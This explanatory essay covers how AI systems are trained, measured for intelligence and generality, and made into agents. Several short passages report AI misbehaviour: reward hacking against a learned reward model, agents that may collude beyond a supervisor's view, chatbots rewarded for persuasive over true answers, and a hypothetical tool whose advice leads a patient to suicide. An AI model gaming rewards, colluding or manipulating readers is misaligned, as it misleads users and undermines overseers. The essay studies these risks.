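Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for one attempt, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Attempts with a positive score become more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and all have the same format. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about the answer. Developers therefore need hard questions that the model can sometimes answer correctly.

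The first model that DeepSeek trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. During this training, DeepSeek didn't show it worked solutions or reward it for particular steps, but its answers grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches.

Some of the improvement may have come from selecting among abilities the model already had. Its original training text contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and Guo and colleagues say that this let it produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select and improve. R1-Zero learned without human demonstrations during reinforcement learning, but unlike AlphaZero, it did not start from scratch.

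The need for a checker limits the method. No simple rule can determine, for example, whether an essay is good. Developers can train a second model to predict which essay people would prefer, but the first model may then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes and earn high rewards for bad writing, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided these learned rewards for reasoning. For its finished model, R1, it used them on general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that learned rewards became feasible only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning skills solid.

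DeepSeek did little of this training on larger software tasks because each test took a long time, so R1 improved only modestly on them. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines, but Guo and colleagues expected the next version to learn to use them, since developers could easily build a training environment for this.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known interpretation of this history is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, he wrote, but general methods eventually do better because they can use more computing power as it gets cheaper. He named two such methods, search and learning, and drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

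Samuel's choices fit this account well. He considered a general-purpose alternative, a network that would learn from reward and punishment, but thought that building in more structure was much more efficient, and he accepted that his approach would need reprogramming for each new use. He was right given the computers of the 1950s, but AlphaZero succeeded with something close to the alternative nearly sixty years later, when far more computing power was available.

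Deep Blue is a weaker example. Sutton presents it as a victory for massive search over methods based on human understanding of chess, and he is right that learning did not play a big role. But Deep Blue's engineers also built a lot of chess knowledge into its chips, and the match against Kasparov cannot show how much search and knowledge each contributed.

In a clearer comparison, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, even though Stockfish had hand-built features and examined about a thousand times as many positions. This is good evidence that learning can beat human knowledge, but it also shows that more search is not always better.

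GPT-3 supports Sutton's point about scale, since OpenAI mostly enlarged an existing method and the model became more capable. It fits less well with his wish for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", because a model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. Sutton could reply that he was criticizing the practice of designing knowledge into a program, and nobody did that here. But the model still depended on human knowledge, which came from its training data instead of its code.

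DeepSeek's results are mixed as well. It trained one intermediate version of R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning chosen to suit human readers, and then used reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's. This version scored slightly lower than R1-Zero on the AIME, at 74.0%, but it did better in coding contests and scored 72.0% on a test of following instructions, against 46.6% for R1-Zero. The two versions also differ in another way, because DeepSeek rewarded the intermediate one for keeping to one language, which slightly hurts performance. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that human guidance generally makes a system perform worse.

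Sutton's lesson is therefore more convincing about features and rules of thumb, such as the value of a bishop, than about goals. All these systems needed people to define success, whether as checkmate, the next word or a passed test. More computing power cannot make up for a bad definition, and reward hacking suggests that it can make the result worse.

### Learning is not generality

A system that learns a skill is not necessarily more general than one programmed with it. The clearest evidence is AlphaZero, which learned almost everything about how to play well but was as narrow a chess player as Deep Blue. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. The chess network chooses among 4,672 possible moves on an 8-by-8 board, and the shogi network chooses among 11,259 on a 9-by-9 board, so neither could accept a position from the other game as input.

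The book *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first system to be both "general *and* strong", because one design learned three games. That is true of the training method, which engineers could apply to a new game much more easily than they could rewrite Deep Blue. But training started again from random numbers each time, so nothing learned in one game carried over to the next. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged the wider problem in 2018, writing that very highly skilled systems often failed on "even slightly modified tasks".

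GPT-3 also learned its skills, but it could attempt a very wide range of tasks because its training contained text about almost everything and a user could describe a new task in words. AlphaZero's training contained only one game. Learning alone therefore does not produce broad ability, but it may be necessary in practice, since none of the five reference systems is both hand-written and general.

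The two properties can also change separately within one line of models. R1-Zero was strong at mathematics but limited in areas such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added human-friendly examples and training on general tasks. The score on AIME, a mathematics exam, rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model responds to general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

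## Generality and the scales that grade it

DeepSeek's R1 is more general than R1-Zero in an obvious sense, because it is about as good at mathematics and much better at other requests. Most pairs of systems are harder to compare. GPT-3 could attempt far more kinds of task than AlphaZero, but it did many of them badly. To measure the difference, researchers have to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and whose performance to compare the system with. Some have tried to settle these choices with a mathematical definition, and others have drawn up practical scales.

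### A score over every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most ambitious definition. It takes the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns it into a formula that does not refer to people.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an agent that detects the bias can do better. Almost any game, exam or job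 fits the same pattern.

The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- *π* is the agent, and *Υ*(*π*) is its score.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
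- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will usually do well in simple environments, and so earn a high score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

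Deep Blue scores very low under this definition. It would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue would earn little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. They concede that a person might not score especially high compared with some learning programs, because the human brain is specialized for information from the human senses.

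Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding *K*(*μ*) would require running every shorter program to check that none describes the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them, so the search might never end. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent on a random sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

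A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on its language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but even 20 extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine, the choice can determine whether an agent scores near the top or the bottom of the scale. One of their examples gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent that takes the good action first scores above 0.999, and the rest score below 0.001.

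Leike and Hutter also proved that for any program that chooses actions, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. With a suitable machine, the payroll program of the 1950s would score near the top. They call such machines unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Anyone using the formula therefore still has to choose which tasks matter, by choosing a reference machine.

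### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet thought the search for an absolute scale was a mistake, because even human intelligence has a limited scope. People find their way well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) concluded that any measure needs a stated range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to people are the only range anyone can meaningfully assess for now.

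He also distinguished intelligence from skill. Developers can give a system almost any skill if they build in enough knowledge or supply enough practice, so a high score on a familiar task may mostly reflect their effort. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks that require it to adapt. In simplified notation, his formula is

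$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

- *T* is a task in the chosen range, and Avg is the average over all of them.
- *θ<sub>T</sub>* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω<sub>T</sub>* is the value that people place on solving it.
- *C* is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and *P<sub>C</sub>* is the probability of that course.
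- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system cannot get from its starting knowledge and the simplest behaviour that worked in training.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives in training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs 0.8, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, and it counts as half as intelligent on that task. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they too depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet offered the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests.

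In his terms, a training procedure can be intelligent, but the fixed program it produces has only skill. AlphaZero's chess network has skill, and any intelligence belongs to the training procedure, which learned three games. Deep Blue had no such procedure, so on this view the intelligence belonged to its engineers. A language model such as GPT-3 fits the distinction less neatly, because it can pick up a pattern from its prompt after training ends.

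To test for intelligence in this sense, Chollet made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In every pair, the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to work out the size of the second and draw it. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 squares. Under the original rules, a test-taker had three attempts, and a single wrong square made an answer wrong.

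ARC's design follows from this definition. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. To keep prior knowledge equal, ARC assumes only the kinds that some developmental psychologists think are innate: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. It requires no language or general knowledge.

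But a score on ARC is just the percentage of puzzles solved, which leaves out priors and experience. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, although it compared performance with cost, not with information as Chollet's formula does. Language models pose another problem. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a model trained on a large part of the web knows far more than an infant.

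AI systems now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, which have two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that draws the right grid for an original puzzle has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related cases. If not, a high score is poor evidence of the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence is only that. Legg and Hutter had already argued against making efficiency part of the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, people would not think the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting computing resources, but Chollet's formula counts information. Legg and Hutter's own formula also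 favours agents that learn from little data, because slow learners miss rewards while they learn. The two definitions differ more over which tasks to include than over efficiency.

### Separating generality from capability

Neither formula measures generality separately, but a metric proposed in 2021 by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors does. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the share that a system solves at each level. The area under this curve is the system's capability, and its generality depends on the curve's shape. A perfectly general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, whatever the subject, while a specialist fails at some easy tasks and solves some very hard ones.

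If *ψ*(*h*) is the share of tasks that the system solves at difficulty *h*, then capability *Ψ* and generality *Γ* are

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}}$$

On a test with difficulties from 0 to 10, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it has a capability of 5. The expression under the root is 2 × 12.5 − 25 = 0, so its generality is infinite. A system that solves half the tasks at every difficulty also has a capability of 5, but the expression is 2 × 25 − 25 = 25, so its generality is only 0.2. Deep Blue would resemble the second system on a test where half the tasks were chess problems it could solve and half were not chess.

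On this metric, a system can be general without being very capable, like an assistant that can do many simple tasks but no hard ones. When the researchers applied it to people, other animals and AI systems, generality and capability did not always go together in individuals, but highly capable groups were rarely less general.

How general a system looks depends on how researchers measure difficulty. They can use a property of the task, such as how much memory it requires, or count how many others fail at it. Multiplying two long numbers is hard for most people and trivial for a computer, so a calculator looks like a specialist on a scale of human difficulty. The choice of tasks also matters, since Deep Blue could look very general on a test of only chess problems.

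### A grid of levels

People who want to grade actual systems have mostly used simpler scales. Morris and colleagues grade ability on a grid, with rows for levels of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. Their placements of systems on the grid date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not graded | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through an online marketplace |
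| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

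From level 2 up, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The best language models of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI".

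The grid rates performance and generality separately, so it doesn't require ranking Deep Blue against ChatGPT. Its rows depend on whether a system is AI as well as on how well it performs. A calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but is at level 0 because it is not AI, and the payroll program would presumably be there too.

The grid also helps compare definitions of AGI. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could do so many things, a standard that corresponds to level 1. Morris and colleagues think most earlier definitions fit level 2 best, and they put OpenAI's definition at level 4. So two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

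OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Economic value is a possible measure of progress, but Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also think the definition implies actual use, in which case a law against using a system could stop it from counting as AGI, however capable it was. The autonomy requirement causes a similar problem, since a system would be disqualified if its owner made it ask permission before every step.

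In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had also drawn up a five-stage scale for its own use. The stages were chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and systems that can do the work of an entire organization. The stages are kinds of use more than levels of ability, and systems need not reach them in order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has already helped scientists make discoveries, though it cannot hold a conversation.

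### Scores and profiles

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a general system must do, or how many, so assigning a system to one of their levels is a matter of judgement. They thought the required share of tasks would be very high but probably below 100%, since no person is good at everything.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten domains of ability, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system with full marks would be AGI. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well on together.

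| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
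| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but GPT-5 scored no higher on long-term memory. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model could be far better at it without gaining a point. Hendrycks and colleagues set this ceiling because they wanted to measure abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined expertise of all such people. They also warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI can automate.

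Burnell and colleagues argued in 2026 that earlier tests missed parts of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. They proposed ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

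Testers would give a system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty, without combining the results into a total score. Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method only with imaginary systems, and they found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects what a system can do in practice.

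### Combining the scores

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Imagine that one system scores 60 in all ten domains, while another scores 100 in five and 20 in the other five. Both average 60, but the second is nearly useless for half of what the test covers. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with such weaknesses should not count as equally general, and uses a family of averages that includes stricter ones:

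$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score in one of the *n* domains. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean takes its place, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The table applies these averages to the two imaginary systems and to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, with each domain scored out of 100.

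| System | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in all ten domains | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 in five, 20 in five | 60 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 scores 0 in long-term memory storage, which makes the geometric mean of its scores 0 regardless of how it does elsewhere. Raising that one score to 30 would increase its average only from 57 to 60, but would raise its geometric mean to about 54.

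Fourati avoids choosing one value of *p* by averaging the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. This gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5, and Fourati takes GPT-5's ordinary average to be 58. But the calculation replaces each zero with an arbitrary tiny positive number. This substitution raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16, and a number a hundred times smaller would raise it only to about 10. Fourati also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. That is weak evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two different tests to match.

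The right average depends on what the score is for. A user who can choose which tasks to give a system can avoid its weaknesses, so the ordinary average may underrate it. The lowest score matters most for a job that needs every ability at once. The choice of average makes more difference for AI systems than for people, because AI systems have much more uneven abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

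Reporting a profile without a total postpones this choice until somebody wants an overall verdict. One possible rule is to call a system human-level when it is above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would pass. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share must be higher, but most people would still fail.

### Which tasks, which people and which system

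Even with a long list of tasks, the score depends on how the tasks are grouped into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two domains. Merging them and averaging their scores would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 61. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54, because the zero would be averaged into a combined memory score of 20. An average that penalizes low scores is therefore especially sensitive to how the domains are divided.

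The two lists of ten also differ in what they emphasize. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a whole faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues give its nearest equivalent, working out what other people know and think, 2% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues also give mathematics its own domain, but Burnell and colleagues have no faculty for it. Both lists describe human abilities reasonably well, but a system could improve a great deal on one while hardly improving on the other.

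The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Most adults cannot program, so a system that programs as well as a weak professional would outperform most of a representative sample. The same system would be below level 2 for programming on the grid, which compares systems with people who can program. Both results are valid, but "human-level" means something different in each.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested how far the choice of definition affects verdicts about AGI, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under Chollet's approach, the levels grid or the ten-domain score. The claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI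 was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts are open to dispute, but the definitions clearly measure different things.

One response is to stop using humans as the standard, as Legg and Hutter did. Their need to choose a reference machine shows how hard it is to find a neutral replacement, which supports Chollet's view that a measure has to start from some chosen range of tasks. Human tasks are a sensible choice for judging what work a machine could take over, but they are a poor guide to abilities that people lack, which Burnell and colleagues admit their list does not yet cover.

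Testers also have to be clear about what they are testing. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, but note that a test of memory for historical events measures searching instead if the system can search the web. They recommend giving the people in the comparison the same tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that the right comparison may depend on the task. For instance, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with drivers who have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers it would replace.

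The same question applies to GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory. One test is to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. With a harness that saved notes and added them to later prompts, GPT-5 could pass without any change to the model. A researcher studying how models learn would have good reason to forbid the notes, but a user who only needed the correct list would not.

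## Agency and the pursuit of goals

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing actions for their effects. It is distinct from autonomy, which users grant. Scales of generality measure what a system can do, but not whether it does anything beyond answering questions. A chatbot could do well on most of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list and still affect the world only through the people who read its replies.

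### What counts as an agent

The broadest well-known definition of an agent comes from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). Under this definition, anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them can count as an agent. A thermostat qualifies because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a stricter definition from a later edition, in which a rational agent picks the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given what it has sensed and its built-in knowledge. A thermostat arguably meets this standard too, because with one sensor and two possible actions, it can hardly do better than to switch the heating on when the room is cold.

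Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observer-dependent test, a system is an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to reach a goal. He called this way of understanding behaviour the intentional stance. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's next move by tracing the signals in its chips, but an opponent who assumed it was trying to win could rule out most of the bad moves. The thermostat is a borderline case. People can predict its behaviour correctly by assuming it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but no better than they can from a description of its switch.

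One mathematical version of Dennett's idea counts a system as an agent if a goal gives a short description of what it does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this could include a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They instead propose a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

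In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse goes the intended way only 25% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left. It passes the test for agency because it changes its choice when the consequences change.

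The same method can distinguish a goal from a means to it. If an experimenter ensured that the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

A finished thermostat fails the causal test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished program does not. For example, AlphaZero's training procedure would pass the test, but its finished chess network would fail.

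A tool-using agent of late 2026 is harder to classify. Its parameters are fixed after training, but it can still learn about changes while it works. If a command that used to delete files now only archives them, the agent can read the new instructions and use a different command. It would probably pass the test when it can find out about the change.

Kenton and colleagues concede that the result depends on which variables a researcher includes in the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) illustrates this with two models of essentially the same mouse. Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in the model that has extra variables for the rules behind each event, but not in the one without them. The paper therefore proposes measuring the degree of goal-directedness, based on how accurately a goal predicts what the system does.

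### Degrees of agency

Chan and colleagues also avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four features that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
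- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system can find and summarize the papers given only the topic. Chan and colleagues did not rate the four systems below, but their definitions suggest roughly these ratings.

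| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None, as its designer fixed the rule | High, but only on the heating | Some | None |
| Deep Blue | High, as nobody chose its moves for it | Low, as an operator moved the pieces | High | High, but only in chess |
| Chatbot answering one question | High | Low, as a person decides what to do with the answer | Some, from training on what people prefer | Little |
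| Tool-using agent | High | High | High | High |

Deep Blue planned much further ahead than the thermostat, but its plans could contain only chess moves, so it could not have planned to distract Kasparov or delay the match. Researchers who see planning as a danger sign usually mean planning combined with an understanding of the wider world.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents along four dimensions, autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy here means the capacity to act without outside direction, so it is closer to an ability than to a permission. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Goal complexity depends largely on whether the system can break a goal into parts and balance them. They rated four systems, including the Go program AlphaGo.

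| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo looked much further ahead than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on goal complexity because it had only one goal. Deep Blue would presumably get similar ratings to AlphaGo.

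The efficacy scale is less convincing. It puts any system with a small effect on the physical world at level 3, so a thermostat would get the same rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as a rough guide and accept that the weights may need to change. They also don't add the four ratings together, which is sensible because a total would hide how much a self-driving car's abilities differ from a chatbot's.

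### The loop that makes an agent

Turning a language model into an agent takes surprisingly little extra software. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a model trained only to imitate human text can be used this way. The added software puts a goal into the prompt at every turn, and the model writes what a person with that goal would probably have written.

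Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why the sales figures for March do not match the bank statement. The harness then runs a loop:

1. Read the state: The harness gives the model the owner's request, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. Choose an action: The model writes a command, such as one that opens the sales file.
3. Run the tool: The harness carries out the command.
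4. Read the result: The harness adds the contents of the file to the record, which becomes part of the model's next input.
5. Repeat: The model chooses another action, perhaps a search for payments that appear in only one of the two files. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns.

The search might fail because the two files use different date formats. The error message goes into the record, and the model can convert the dates and try again. A chatbot that has to answer in one go can only guess what the files contain. The model's weights don't change during the loop, so any progress on the task is saved in the record and in the files the agent has changed.

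The length of the record is limited because a model can take in only so much text at once. For longer jobs, the harness saves notes and retrieves them when they become relevant. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect this kind of memory to let agents pursue more complex goals, since an agent can't carry out a plan over several weeks if it forgets the plan.

Several loops can also run at once. One agent divides a job into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and combines the results. This saves time when the parts don't depend on one another, and one copy can check another's work. Bengio and colleagues note that copies can exchange information much faster than people, who are limited to speech and writing. But teams can fail in new ways. Agents may work at cross purposes or collude, and a supervisor who reads one agent's record may miss what the whole team is doing.

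### Whether capable systems could remain tools

The same language model can answer questions or run in a loop, so developers can choose whether to make it an agent. People who study AI risk have long disagreed about whether developers will still have that choice with very capable systems.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticized the institute, a research group now called MIRI, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He proposed building "tools" instead. Both kinds of program would calculate which action best achieves some aim, given the available data. An agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would display it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores several routes and shows the best one, but the driver decides whether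 to take it. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no reason to trick anybody, because it is not trying to make the driver follow the route.

Karnofsky thought that almost all software could run this way and that people should therefore expect the same of advanced AI. He answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data by saying that it could work from a fixed set of data and recommend collecting more.

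Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and a player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. People might be unable to check a DNA sequence that a tool recommends as a cure for cancer. Its designers could program it to choose explanations that people understand, but then it would be selecting its words for their effect on the reader. In an example he took from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and removes the disease at no cost.

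Yudkowsky also denied that software usually waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. He did not rule out a tool as the best design, but he thought it would need much the same safety research as an agent.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for answers that people cannot check. A driver can see where a suggested route goes and loses little by ignoring it. For harder questions, his worry that a system might choose words for their effect has proved realistic, because training chatbots on people's ratings can reward persuasive answers over true ones, even if the chatbot never uses a tool.

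*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's own advice may lead people to build an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan using everything they own, the answer may be to put the AI in charge, because it is one of their most useful possessions. A person would still have to accept the plan, but they would have good reason to.

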